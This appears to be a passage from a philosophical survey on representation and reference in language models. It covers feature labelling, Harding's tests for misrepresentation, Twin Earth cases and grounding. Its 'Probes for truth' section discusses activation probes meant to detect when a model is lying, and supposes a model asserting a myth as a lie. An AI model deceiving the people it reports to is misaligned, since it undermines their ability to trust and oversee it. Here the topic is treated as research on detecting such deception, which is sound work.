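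The study's formal definition of goal misgeneralization avoids this question. A path meets the definition if it is more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for one following an arbitrary rule, and if it also earns little reward. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed system, compared with 0.07 for the path of a system that got stuck. This separates a system with the wrong goal from one that has broken down, but the goal is wrong because it differs from the one the designers intended.

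In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. They call this a failure if the agent was meant to collect lines, but the same behaviour would be a success if it was meant to collect yellow things.

### Naming a feature by what activates it

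Features in a language model usually have no designer whose intention researchers could consult, so researchers assign a feature content by looking at what activates it. They run the model on a large body of text, record how active the feature is at each token, collect the passages with the highest values, and look for what those passages have in common. In 2023 Bills and colleagues automated the last step for single neurons.

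In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had found it using only text. When they set the feature to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

A list of passages is a sample of the things to which the feature applies, so this method infers the feature's content from part of its extension. One risk is that the passages share more than one property. They all concern the Golden Gate Bridge, but they also all concern a San Francisco landmark and a large red suspension bridge. To choose among these labels, researchers need passages that fit one label but not the others, such as passages about Alcatraz or about red suspension bridges elsewhere.

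Second, whoever writes the label has to decide which passages are mistakes. If 19 of the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly are about the Golden Gate Bridge and one is about Alcatraz, a researcher can label the feature "Golden Gate Bridge" and treat the Alcatraz passage as a mistake, or label it "San Francisco landmarks" and treat all 20 as correct. A short list can also leave out the exceptions. If 2% of the passages that activate a feature are about Alcatraz, a random sample of 20 has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of including none of them. A list of the 20 strongest is even more likely to leave them out if Alcatraz activates the feature only weakly.

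Even a complete list of passages would not distinguish between two ways of thinking about the bridge, just as a list of every sample of water would not distinguish the concept WATER from the concept H2O. The researcher's choice of words can therefore make the label look more precise than the evidence justifies.

Forcing the feature to a high value provides a different kind of evidence. If the feature stood for San Francisco landmarks in general, we would expect the model to talk about Alcatraz as well. The model's focus on the bridge therefore supports the narrower label. However, the experiment measures the feature's effect on the model's output, and a feature that merely made the model more likely to write the bridge's name could have had much the same effect.

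### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets a stronger standard. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding gives an experimental test for each condition, and presents the conditions as building blocks that different theories of content can share, not as a complete definition.

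To test whether activations carry information about a property, we check whether a probe can predict the property from them on inputs it has not seen. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), the uncertainty about *Z* before we look at the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss is never lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*). Suppose half of all sentences have singular subjects, so that *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural with an average loss of 0.2 bits. Then the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

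To test whether a model uses a property, researchers alter its activations so that probes can no longer recover the property's value, while probes for other properties give nearly the same results as before. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in a way that reflects the loss. For example, suppose a model continuing "The man with the children" initially assigns 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the activations carried the subject's number and the model used it, removing that information should bring the two probabilities closer to 50% each. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence that the model had used the subject's number, even though the output changed.

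The third test is for misrepresentation. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. To check, the researcher changes the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word.

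Millière and Buckner apply the three tests to grammatical number. First, a probe shows that a model's activations encode whether the subject is singular or plural. Second, researchers remove that information and check whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that it impaired agreement. The third test applies when the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, and shifting them to singular makes the model produce a singular verb, this is evidence that the activations encoded the wrong number and that this caused the error. It is not conclusive, because the shift might have changed something else too.

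This seems to provide a way to find errors inside a network, which we lacked in the case of the meadow. But the third test gives an ambiguous result when we apply it to the network that follows the grass rule. A probe for cows, trained on the original pictures, is also a probe for grass, since the labels are the same. When we show the network the empty meadow, the probe outputs "cow", and if we shift the activations to "no cow", the network's answer changes to "no". The engineers will say that we corrected a misrepresentation of cows, while the botanist will say that we spoiled a correct representation of grass.

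The test gives different verdicts because it counts a change as an improvement only relative to a task, which Harding openly stipulates. One can also test on inputs where one of the correlated properties is present without the other. If it is still impossible to change one without the other, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. Millière and Buckner likewise hold that the tests cannot by themselves show that a state is capable of being wrong. The third test becomes a useful diagnosis only after a theory of content has supplied the standard of correctness, for example from the history that selected the state. They report Chalmers's view that the condition is a requirement for a good theory of content rather than a principle that determines what a state represents.

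*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. That is reasonable for deciding whether a state is a representation. It is less helpful for deciding what the state represents, because whether a feature represents grass or cows determines which answers would be mistakes.

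Grammatical number is an easier case than the meadow. In "The keys are", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, but in "The keys to the cabinet are", the nearest noun is "cabinet". A model that continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" could have misrepresented the number of the subject or correctly represented the number of the nearest noun. But ordinary text contains many sentences of the second kind, and in nearly all of them the verb agrees with the subject, so a model that followed the nearest noun would have had a higher loss in training. This gives a standard for misrepresentation that does not depend on what an engineer had in mind.

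A network can sometimes learn the intended property even when its training data do not separate that property from another. Millière and Buckner cite experiments by Ahuja and colleagues in which models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still got agreement right when many words came between them. The CoinRun agent, whose training data were similarly ambiguous, learned the unintended property. Since the data permitted both outcomes in both cases, something about the networks and how they learn must explain the different results.

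### Probes for truth

The same ambiguity matters for attempts to detect when a model is lying. If a model's activations show whether it takes a statement to be true, researchers could compare them with what it says. According to Williams and colleagues, this research began in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell used one kind of probe, and Burns and colleagues another, to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell said they aimed to extract the model's "internal belief".

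A direction on which true and false statements differ may track truth. It may also track what most people believe, or what the text is likely to assert, since the three usually go together in simple factual statements. They come apart in cases like these:

| Statement | True | Most people believe it | The text will assert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact in an encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes |
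| Popular myth repeated in casual talk | no | yes | yes |
| Popular myth in a book that debunks it | no | yes | no |
| Surprising result in a scientific article | yes | no | yes |
| Flat-earth claim in a flat-earth pamphlet | no | no | yes |

Three properties allow eight combinations. If a probe is trained only on statements with all three properties and statements with none, the examples don't determine how to classify the other six combinations, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit the examples perfectly.

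Lie detection depends on which of these rules the direction follows. A direction that tracks what the text will assert would be useless, because it would agree with the model's output whether or not the model was lying. One that tracks popular opinion would work on familiar facts but miss a lie that repeated a common myth.

In a study first circulated in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some of these probes had not learned to detect truth. As Millière and Buckner report, probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the probes must have systematically given wrong answers, perhaps because they responded to the association between Paris and France in "Paris is not the capital of France" just as they did in the sentence without "not". They may have learned to detect something like "is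 a simple, positive sentence found on Wikipedia". Like the cow on a beach, the negations separate properties that occurred together in the training data.

The two philosophers also objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, both criticisms influenced later work. In 2024 Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to address the failure to generalize, and intervened on activations to see whether the directions they found affected the output in the right way. This work meets more of the standard, because it makes it less likely that the directions merely mark positive sentences and gives some evidence that the model uses them.

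Interventions alone cannot rule out the possibility in the last column of the table, though. If pushing activations along a direction makes a model call a false statement true, the direction may represent truth, or it may represent that the text is about to assert the statement, since both predict the same change. Ruling out the second possibility requires contexts like the pamphlet, where a false continuation is likely. If the direction still marks the flat-earth claim as false while the model writes it, the direction does not track what the text will assert.

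Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four requirements for a belief-like state: it should track the truth, fit logically with the system's other such states, be readable by the same method across subject areas, and guide what the system does. They think a state can meet these requirements to different degrees, which suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no verdict. A state could reliably guide a model's answers about geography and still fail on negations or in chemistry. Measuring how strongly a model believes something is harder still. Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that one common measure, the probability of an output, concerns which tokens come next, and that nobody has shown how to derive confidence in a proposition from it.

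If a probe for truth met all four requirements, Harding's third test could be applied to it. Suppose a model's output affirms a popular myth, and the probe classifies the model's activations as "true". If shifting the activations to "false" makes the model deny the myth, the model seems to have been mistaken. If the probe had already classified them as "false" when the model affirmed the myth, the output would need an explanation other than a mistake, such as role play or a lie. If the probe's direction instead tracks popular opinion, the activations in the first case were correct, since most people believe the myth.

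### From features to attitudes

Even correct labels for every feature would not tell us what a model believes. In a 2025 paper on what he calls propositional interpretability, Chalmers points out that talk of features covers very different kinds of content. Williams and colleagues explain that a feature might represent an object or a property, such as a house or being on fire, or a whole proposition, such as that the house is on fire. A list of active features does not show how they fit together. If the list contains MARE, DONKEY and KICKING, the model could represent either that the mare kicked the donkey or that the donkey kicked the mare.

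There is some evidence about how models keep such things apart. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that on certain tasks language models mark a thing and its attribute as belonging together by adding a vector to the activations for each. A researcher who looked only for features such as MARE and KICKING could miss this mark, because it shows which items go together, not what they are.

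Researchers also need to find the model's attitude to the proposition. Believing that the house is on fire and intending to set it on fire involve the same proposition, and so could involve the same features. The two attitudes differ in what they lead to, so to tell them apart in a model, researchers would have to trace how the state affects later processing and output. Chalmers suggests looking for "generalized" attitudes, which resemble human beliefs and desires in some respects but need not share all their properties. A model that writes a story about a burning house may well represent the fire without believing in it or wanting it.

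## Whether the words of language models refer

When a chatbot prints "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain", readers take the sentence to be about water. They could be right even if no feature inside the model represents water, just as a sentence in a cookbook is about water although the book has no internal states that represent it. They could also be wrong, and supplying all the meaning themselves, as they would if the wind had blown the same marks into sand. So whether a model's words refer is a separate question from what its internal states represent.

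### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised what he called the symbol grounding problem for programs that manipulate symbols by rules. The problem is how symbols could mean something by themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of a learner who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for the word that means "horse" leads to more Chinese words, whose entries lead to still more. The learner can find out which characters follow which, but never seems to connect them with horses. Harnad proposed connecting symbols with representations that come from the senses.

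Language models compute with vectors, and similar words have nearby vectors. A sceptic can object that these vectors are related only to each other, just as the words in a dictionary are defined only by other words. Bender and Koller made this point with a story. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the islanders itself. Its replies look sensible, but it doesn't seem to mean anything when it sends the signal for "coconut".

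Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that current language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the islanders may never notice that the octopus is the one replying. The argument then depends only on whether sensible replies have any meaning of their own, and no longer on what the octopus can do.

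Both stories are about what the learner can find out and leave out where the words came from. The islanders sent the signal for "coconut" because there were coconuts on the beach, and people who had seen horses wrote the dictionary.

### Two models with the same weights

Oscar and Twin Oscar use "water" for different liquids although their psychology is the same. Two language models can be exactly alike, so they allow a stricter version of the story. Suppose engineers on Earth and on Twin Earth each train a model on everything written in English before 1750. Nobody on either planet could yet distinguish H2O from XYZ, so we can suppose that the two sets of texts match letter for letter. (Later texts would differ, because chemists on Earth write "H2O" and those on Twin Earth write "XYZ".) The engineers use the same program, start from the same random numbers and present the texts in the same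 order. Training then adjusts the weights, which set the strengths of the network's connections, in the same way at every step, and the result is two identical files. An old objection to the original story is that Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate of Oscar, because his cells would contain XYZ. It doesn't apply here, because neither file contains any liquid.

If "water" refers to anything when these models print it, it presumably refers to H2O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's, since people on Earth were writing about H2O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ. Examining the weights could not reveal this difference. A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that neither model's word refers to anything. But if the words do refer to these different liquids, the weights alone do not determine what they refer to.

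Now suppose someone on Earth sends the file to Twin Earth, where an engineer saves it over the local one. Every bit on the disk stays the same. But if reference depends on the text that shaped the weights, the machine's word "water" used to refer to XYZ and now refers to H2O. This sounds odd, but the same is true of books. If a traveller brings a cookery book from Earth, the word "water" in it still refers to H2O, even if a local author has written an identical book in which it refers to XYZ.

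One could instead hold that reference depends on the community that now uses the model. The two answers differ only when a file has moved:

| Planet of training | Planet of use | "Water", by the training text | "Water", by the present users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | Twin Earth | XYZ | XYZ |
| Earth | Twin Earth | H2O | XYZ |
| Twin Earth | Earth | XYZ | H2O |

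After many years on Twin Earth, Oscar would presumably come to use "water" for the local liquid. A language model's weights normally don't change with use, so the model would not change in this way unless engineers trained it further on local text. But a conversation can change what the word refers to more quickly. If a Twin Earth sailor asks how to keep water fresh and the model answers that water keeps best in glass, "water" in the answer seems to continue the sailor's use and so to refer to XYZ. The same model might then use "water" for H2O in a story and for XYZ in a reply.

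Computer storage adds a complication with no human counterpart, because some systems keep only one copy of identical files. If a museum kept both models on such a system, a single set of weights would have two training histories. Only the name of the file a visitor clicked on would connect an output with one history rather than the other. "Water" might then refer to both liquids, as "jade" refers to two minerals, or it might be indeterminate which one it refers to.

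### Inherited reference

Luke, a logic student, first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from an article that consists of one sentence: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, he says something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his information, it would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

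In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue against the sceptic with the example of Luke, who has never met Peano, could not tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantial belief about him, which is false. Luke lacks much of what a language model lacks, yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano. They explain this by the word's natural history, the causal and historical links between a community's use of a word and the thing it stands for. Ants that happened to trace a sentence containing "Peano" in sand would not have said anything about him, because no such history connects their tracks with him.

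The sceptic argued that a model receives only the forms of words, and that forms do not determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have a history, because people had already used them to refer. This history can determine what a word refers to even if the word's user knows nothing about that history. Luke, for example, does not know that the name he uses leads back to Peano rather than Gödel.

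They do not claim to have shown that models' words refer. A model's use of "Peano" would refer to Peano only if the model belonged to a community whose use of the name leads back to him, and they leave open whether models do. They also allow that a model might belong to many communities at once, which could make the reference of its words indeterminate, though they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree. They ask only whether the words refer, not whether the model understands them or itself refers to anything.

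Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with others is through a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that his words refer, which supports the claim that words can refer to things their user has never perceived. The example is weaker evidence that language models' words refer, since Izzy presumably wants to get out, and his words may refer partly because he has desires and intentions.

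### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag objects in *Language Models and Externalism* that natural history does not explain reference even for people. He relies on the idea that an explanation must identify a difference. Suppose John has paresis, which only people with untreated syphilis get, and José and Maryan don't have it. If John is the only one of the three who had untreated syphilis, this explains why he has paresis and they don't, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

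Natural history can explain in this way why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, which played no part in the history of our word, but it cannot explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Whenever people have used the word in front of H2O, oxygen was there too, so the word's history connects it to both.

Ostertag points out that chemists do not use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. They also ask for glasses of drinking water, and even in the laboratory, what they count as water depends on the experiment. A warm water bath may contain the usual mixture of hydrogen isotopes, while a study of how isotopes affect a reaction may need something more specific. So if ordinary speakers defer to chemists, they have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to avoid requiring.

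This is the qua problem again. It is a good objection to the claim that history alone explains reference, but a weaker one to the claim that models can inherit reference. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* separates Kripke's account of how a word first gets its referent from his account of how later speakers take the word over. The difficulty about oxygen concerns the first. Whatever made "water" refer to H2O and not to oxygen happened long before anyone trained a language model. A model's word could refer to H2O because it comes from ours. We would then need to explain why the model's word counts as a continuation of ours, and not just as a string with the same letters.

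### Intending to keep the reference

Kripke held that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she is not using it to refer to the emperor. Ostertag thinks this requirement makes it much harder to argue that models' words refer, though he grants that the words could refer if models have such intentions or if reference does not require them.

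Mandelkern and Linzen also consider the requirement. They reject any version that requires speakers to think explicitly about reference or linguistic communities, since young children use words that refer without thinking about either. They leave open whether models could have a simpler, implicit intention to use words as others do.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models cannot refer. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes that she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so the meaning of "bat" depended on what she intended, not on the interpretation her listeners found most natural. Sita need not have thought about the word's meaning to have this intention. For Hattiangadi and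 Schoubye, the intention is implicit and consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept BAT, rather than the equipment concept, explains what she said.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model has nothing like an implicit intention. Its tokens often don't correspond to words or other meaningful units. It uses the same vector for "bat" whichever kind is meant. Training rewards it only for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about tokens. The second reason is weak because, as Schüle noted, a model's activations for a word differ between contexts. If these differences affect what the model prints next, they come fairly close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as an implicit intention. The third reason holds only if training to predict tokens can't give a state any content beyond tokens, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it sometimes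 can.

Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples supports the other side. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window but doesn't know which kind, and later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what "bat" means in her report. They think people rarely use words this way, but if it is possible at all, perhaps a model's words always get their meaning from someone else's intention.

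It would still be hard to say whose intention determines what a model's words refer to. Its training text uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment, and "Muhammad" for many different people. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if the main source for "Muhammad" were a famous boxer, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. The natural reply is that the chatbot got the name from the customer's message or file, not from its training. This seems right, but it needs a theory of when a recent source overrides older ones. When people use a name, the speaker's intention usually determines which source matters.

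Koch argues that training can replace the intention that Kripke required of speakers. He assumes that models have no mental states, so they cannot intend anything. On his reading, Kripke required an intention only to make sure that people go on using a name as others have used it. Once someone has learned a name, she needs no further intention each time she says it, as long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. But something must ensure continuity when she first learns the name. In a model, he thinks, training ensures it, because engineers build models to use words as the training texts use them.

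A user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark, and it may then write about the aardvark's diet. Koch can explain this case, since he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user for the length of a chat. A more serious objection is that training rewards a model for putting words where people put them, and the twin models show that this does not fix what the words refer to. But Luke's intention to use "Peano" as others do doesn't identify a particular man either. It only keeps whatever reference the name already had. If that is enough for Luke's word to refer, it is not obvious why training could not do the same for a model's words.

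Other philosophers deny that such an intention is needed. Ostertag mentions Cappelen and Max Deutsch, who argue that reference does not depend on deferring to a community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a proposal, which they attribute to Pepp among others, that a model's output gets its meaning much as a copying machine's output does.

### Photocopies and coined names

If a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to make a copy. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare language models to the photocopier. On their view, which they call bibliotechnism, language models are a technology for passing on what people have written, like libraries and printing presses. The models have no beliefs, desires or intentions on this view, so their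 words can only inherit meaning from people's words.

The obvious difficulty is that language models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a much simpler program that picks single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, just as it would on a photocopy. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance. Next they consider a program that takes a sentence and replaces each name with another. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original.

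Grammar alone is not enough for meaning, since some grammatical sentences are nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve the intelligibility of their training text, where a text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models mostly produce intelligible text when trained on it, but would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

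Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the training text had been in English*, the model would plausibly have learned the same weights and produced the same output. They conclude that models respond to statistical patterns that go with intelligibility rather than to intelligibility itself. But speakers of English* would have understood both the training text and the output, so the example changes what the text means but not whether it is intelligible. It confirms that weights don't determine meaning, but it is not a good test of whether models preserve intelligibility.

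Lederman and Mahowald raise what they consider a more serious problem for their own view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and relate some facts. The output described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited this reference if nobody in the training text had used it for him. In another example, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then describes it. No one could have referred to those parts before, because they did not exist.

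Perhaps someone else's intention gives the new names their reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates and find a problem with each:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might supply it, but models without such training could probably do these tasks as well.
- The designers might supply it, but if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probability of sentences, it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred.
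- The user might supply it, but the same request could reach the model by chance, from a program that generates random prompts.
- Readers might supply it, but then it is hard to explain why marks left by the wind, or a frog's croak that sounds like "rain" and predicts rain, do not have linguistic meaning.

The problem disappears if models have intentions. According to interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Knowing that a person wants coffee helps us predict a great deal about what they will do, whereas saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing new about apples. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have some reason to treat language models like the person in this example. They don't argue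 that interpretationism is true, and someone who thinks intentions require a particular internal structure will not accept this solution.

Koch's account suggests a less demanding one, since he allows that a model could introduce a name by description. The description would consist of words with inherited reference, and the new name would refer to whatever fitted it. This works well for the picture, where "the square at the top" picks out one part, but less well for Marion Starlight, because Louis de Saint-Just, another member of the Committee, was executed on the same day as Robespierre and fits much of the description. If the name refers to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just, this may depend on what in the model led it to print those facts. Researchers could check whether a feature for Robespierre was active, but they would first need to know that the feature represents him.

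### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about a model's vectors. They call it the vector grounding problem: how can a vector refer to something in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation? They think much of the dispute results from using "grounding" for five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation with | Example for "dog" |
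|---|---|---|
| Referential | things in the world | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | representations from perception or action | an image of a dog |
| Relational | other words or concepts | "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | another speaker's interpretation | a shared understanding of "dog" |
| Epistemic | stored information | an entry in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation with another, which leaves open what the second one is about. For example, linking the word "dog" with a stored image of a dog helps only if the image already represents dogs. They make an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people make with them.

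Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also counts against Harnad's solution, and against the common assumption that models need cameras or bodies for their words to refer. They think images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, connects vectors for words with vectors for pictures, but they doubt that this training gives its internal states the task of tracking anything beyond which captions go with which pictures. The claim that images are not sufficient is plausible in general but less convincing for CLIP. People usually put "dog" under a photograph because it shows a dog, so a state that tracked dogs would help CLIP match captions to pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a similar kind of usefulness can give content to the states of a model trained only on text.

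### Two routes to grounded states

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of content like Neander's and Shea's, which hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it. They consider the first condition easy to meet. Most people can think about enriched uranium even though they know about it only from others. A model also gets its information about the world through people.

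Functions are harder to establish, because a model's immediate task is only to predict tokens. One possible source is later training on human preferences, which Williams also thinks can give a model the task of getting facts right. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers. On this account, these states acquire the function of tracking the facts that make the answers true. They can have this function even if the model sometimes makes mistakes.

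In 2024 Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a stage of training as minor as fine-tuning gave models intentionality, when models are already impressive before fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reasonably reply that having meaning is different from being impressive, since many simple animals have states that represent things. Lederman and Mahowald make the related point that untuned models also produce text that seems meaningful. But even if they are right, this would show only that an untuned model's words can refer, not that its internal states do.

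A more serious problem is that judges can prefer only what seems true to them. If they all share a popular misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it. So a state that tuning reinforces could have the function of tracking what judges believe, just as the network trained on cows could have been tracking grass. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. But the worry is hard to set aside, because whether repeating the misconception is an error depends on which content the state has.

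The second route needs no tuning. A situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that its activations encoded the position on the board. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations that marked each square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed a disc in the activations from the opponent's to the current player's, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

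These results are good evidence that the model used the encoding, but weaker evidence of reference to anything outside the text. The list of moves determines the position completely, whether or not anyone placed a disc on a real board, so a state that tracks the position may track only a complicated property of the list. Ordinary text doesn't determine the facts in this way. In the Twin Earth example, H2O and XYZ would explain the same sentences equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect this route to work only in limited domains, because most text has nothing like the fixed rules of a game.

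### Words that refer without a matching internal state

A word can refer even if nothing in the system that produced it represents the same thing. In the simplest example, the words on a photocopy refer to things that nothing in the photocopier represents. A program that picks words at random from a list is closer to a language model because it generates its own text. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the word "Shakespeare" in its output refers to the poet, even though no state in the program has the function of tracking him.

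Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a case that supports the same point about full language models. Suppose one model is trained to predict text and then tuned. Another is only trained to predict text, but by coincidence ends up with the same weights. On their view, states that got their content from tuning in the first model lack that content in the second. Yet both models learned their words from people's writing. If that history is enough for reference, a word can refer to the same thing in both models' output, while the corresponding state represents that thing only in the first model. They also imagine a third model that has the same weights by chance, without any training. Its states have no content on their account, and because it never learned from people's writing, its words can't get their reference from that history.

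Coelho Mollo and Millière would explain the second model's words differently, because they derive the meaning of a model's output from its internal states. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument does not depend on internal states, so the two accounts can disagree about the same sentence. A word in a model's output can also refer to one thing while the internal state that produced it represents another. Suppose tuning on Earth gives one of a model's states the function of tracking facts about H2O, and someone then copies the model to Twin Earth. When the copy answers the sailor, its word "water" may refer to XYZ because the sailor's did, while the state that produced the word still represents H2O.
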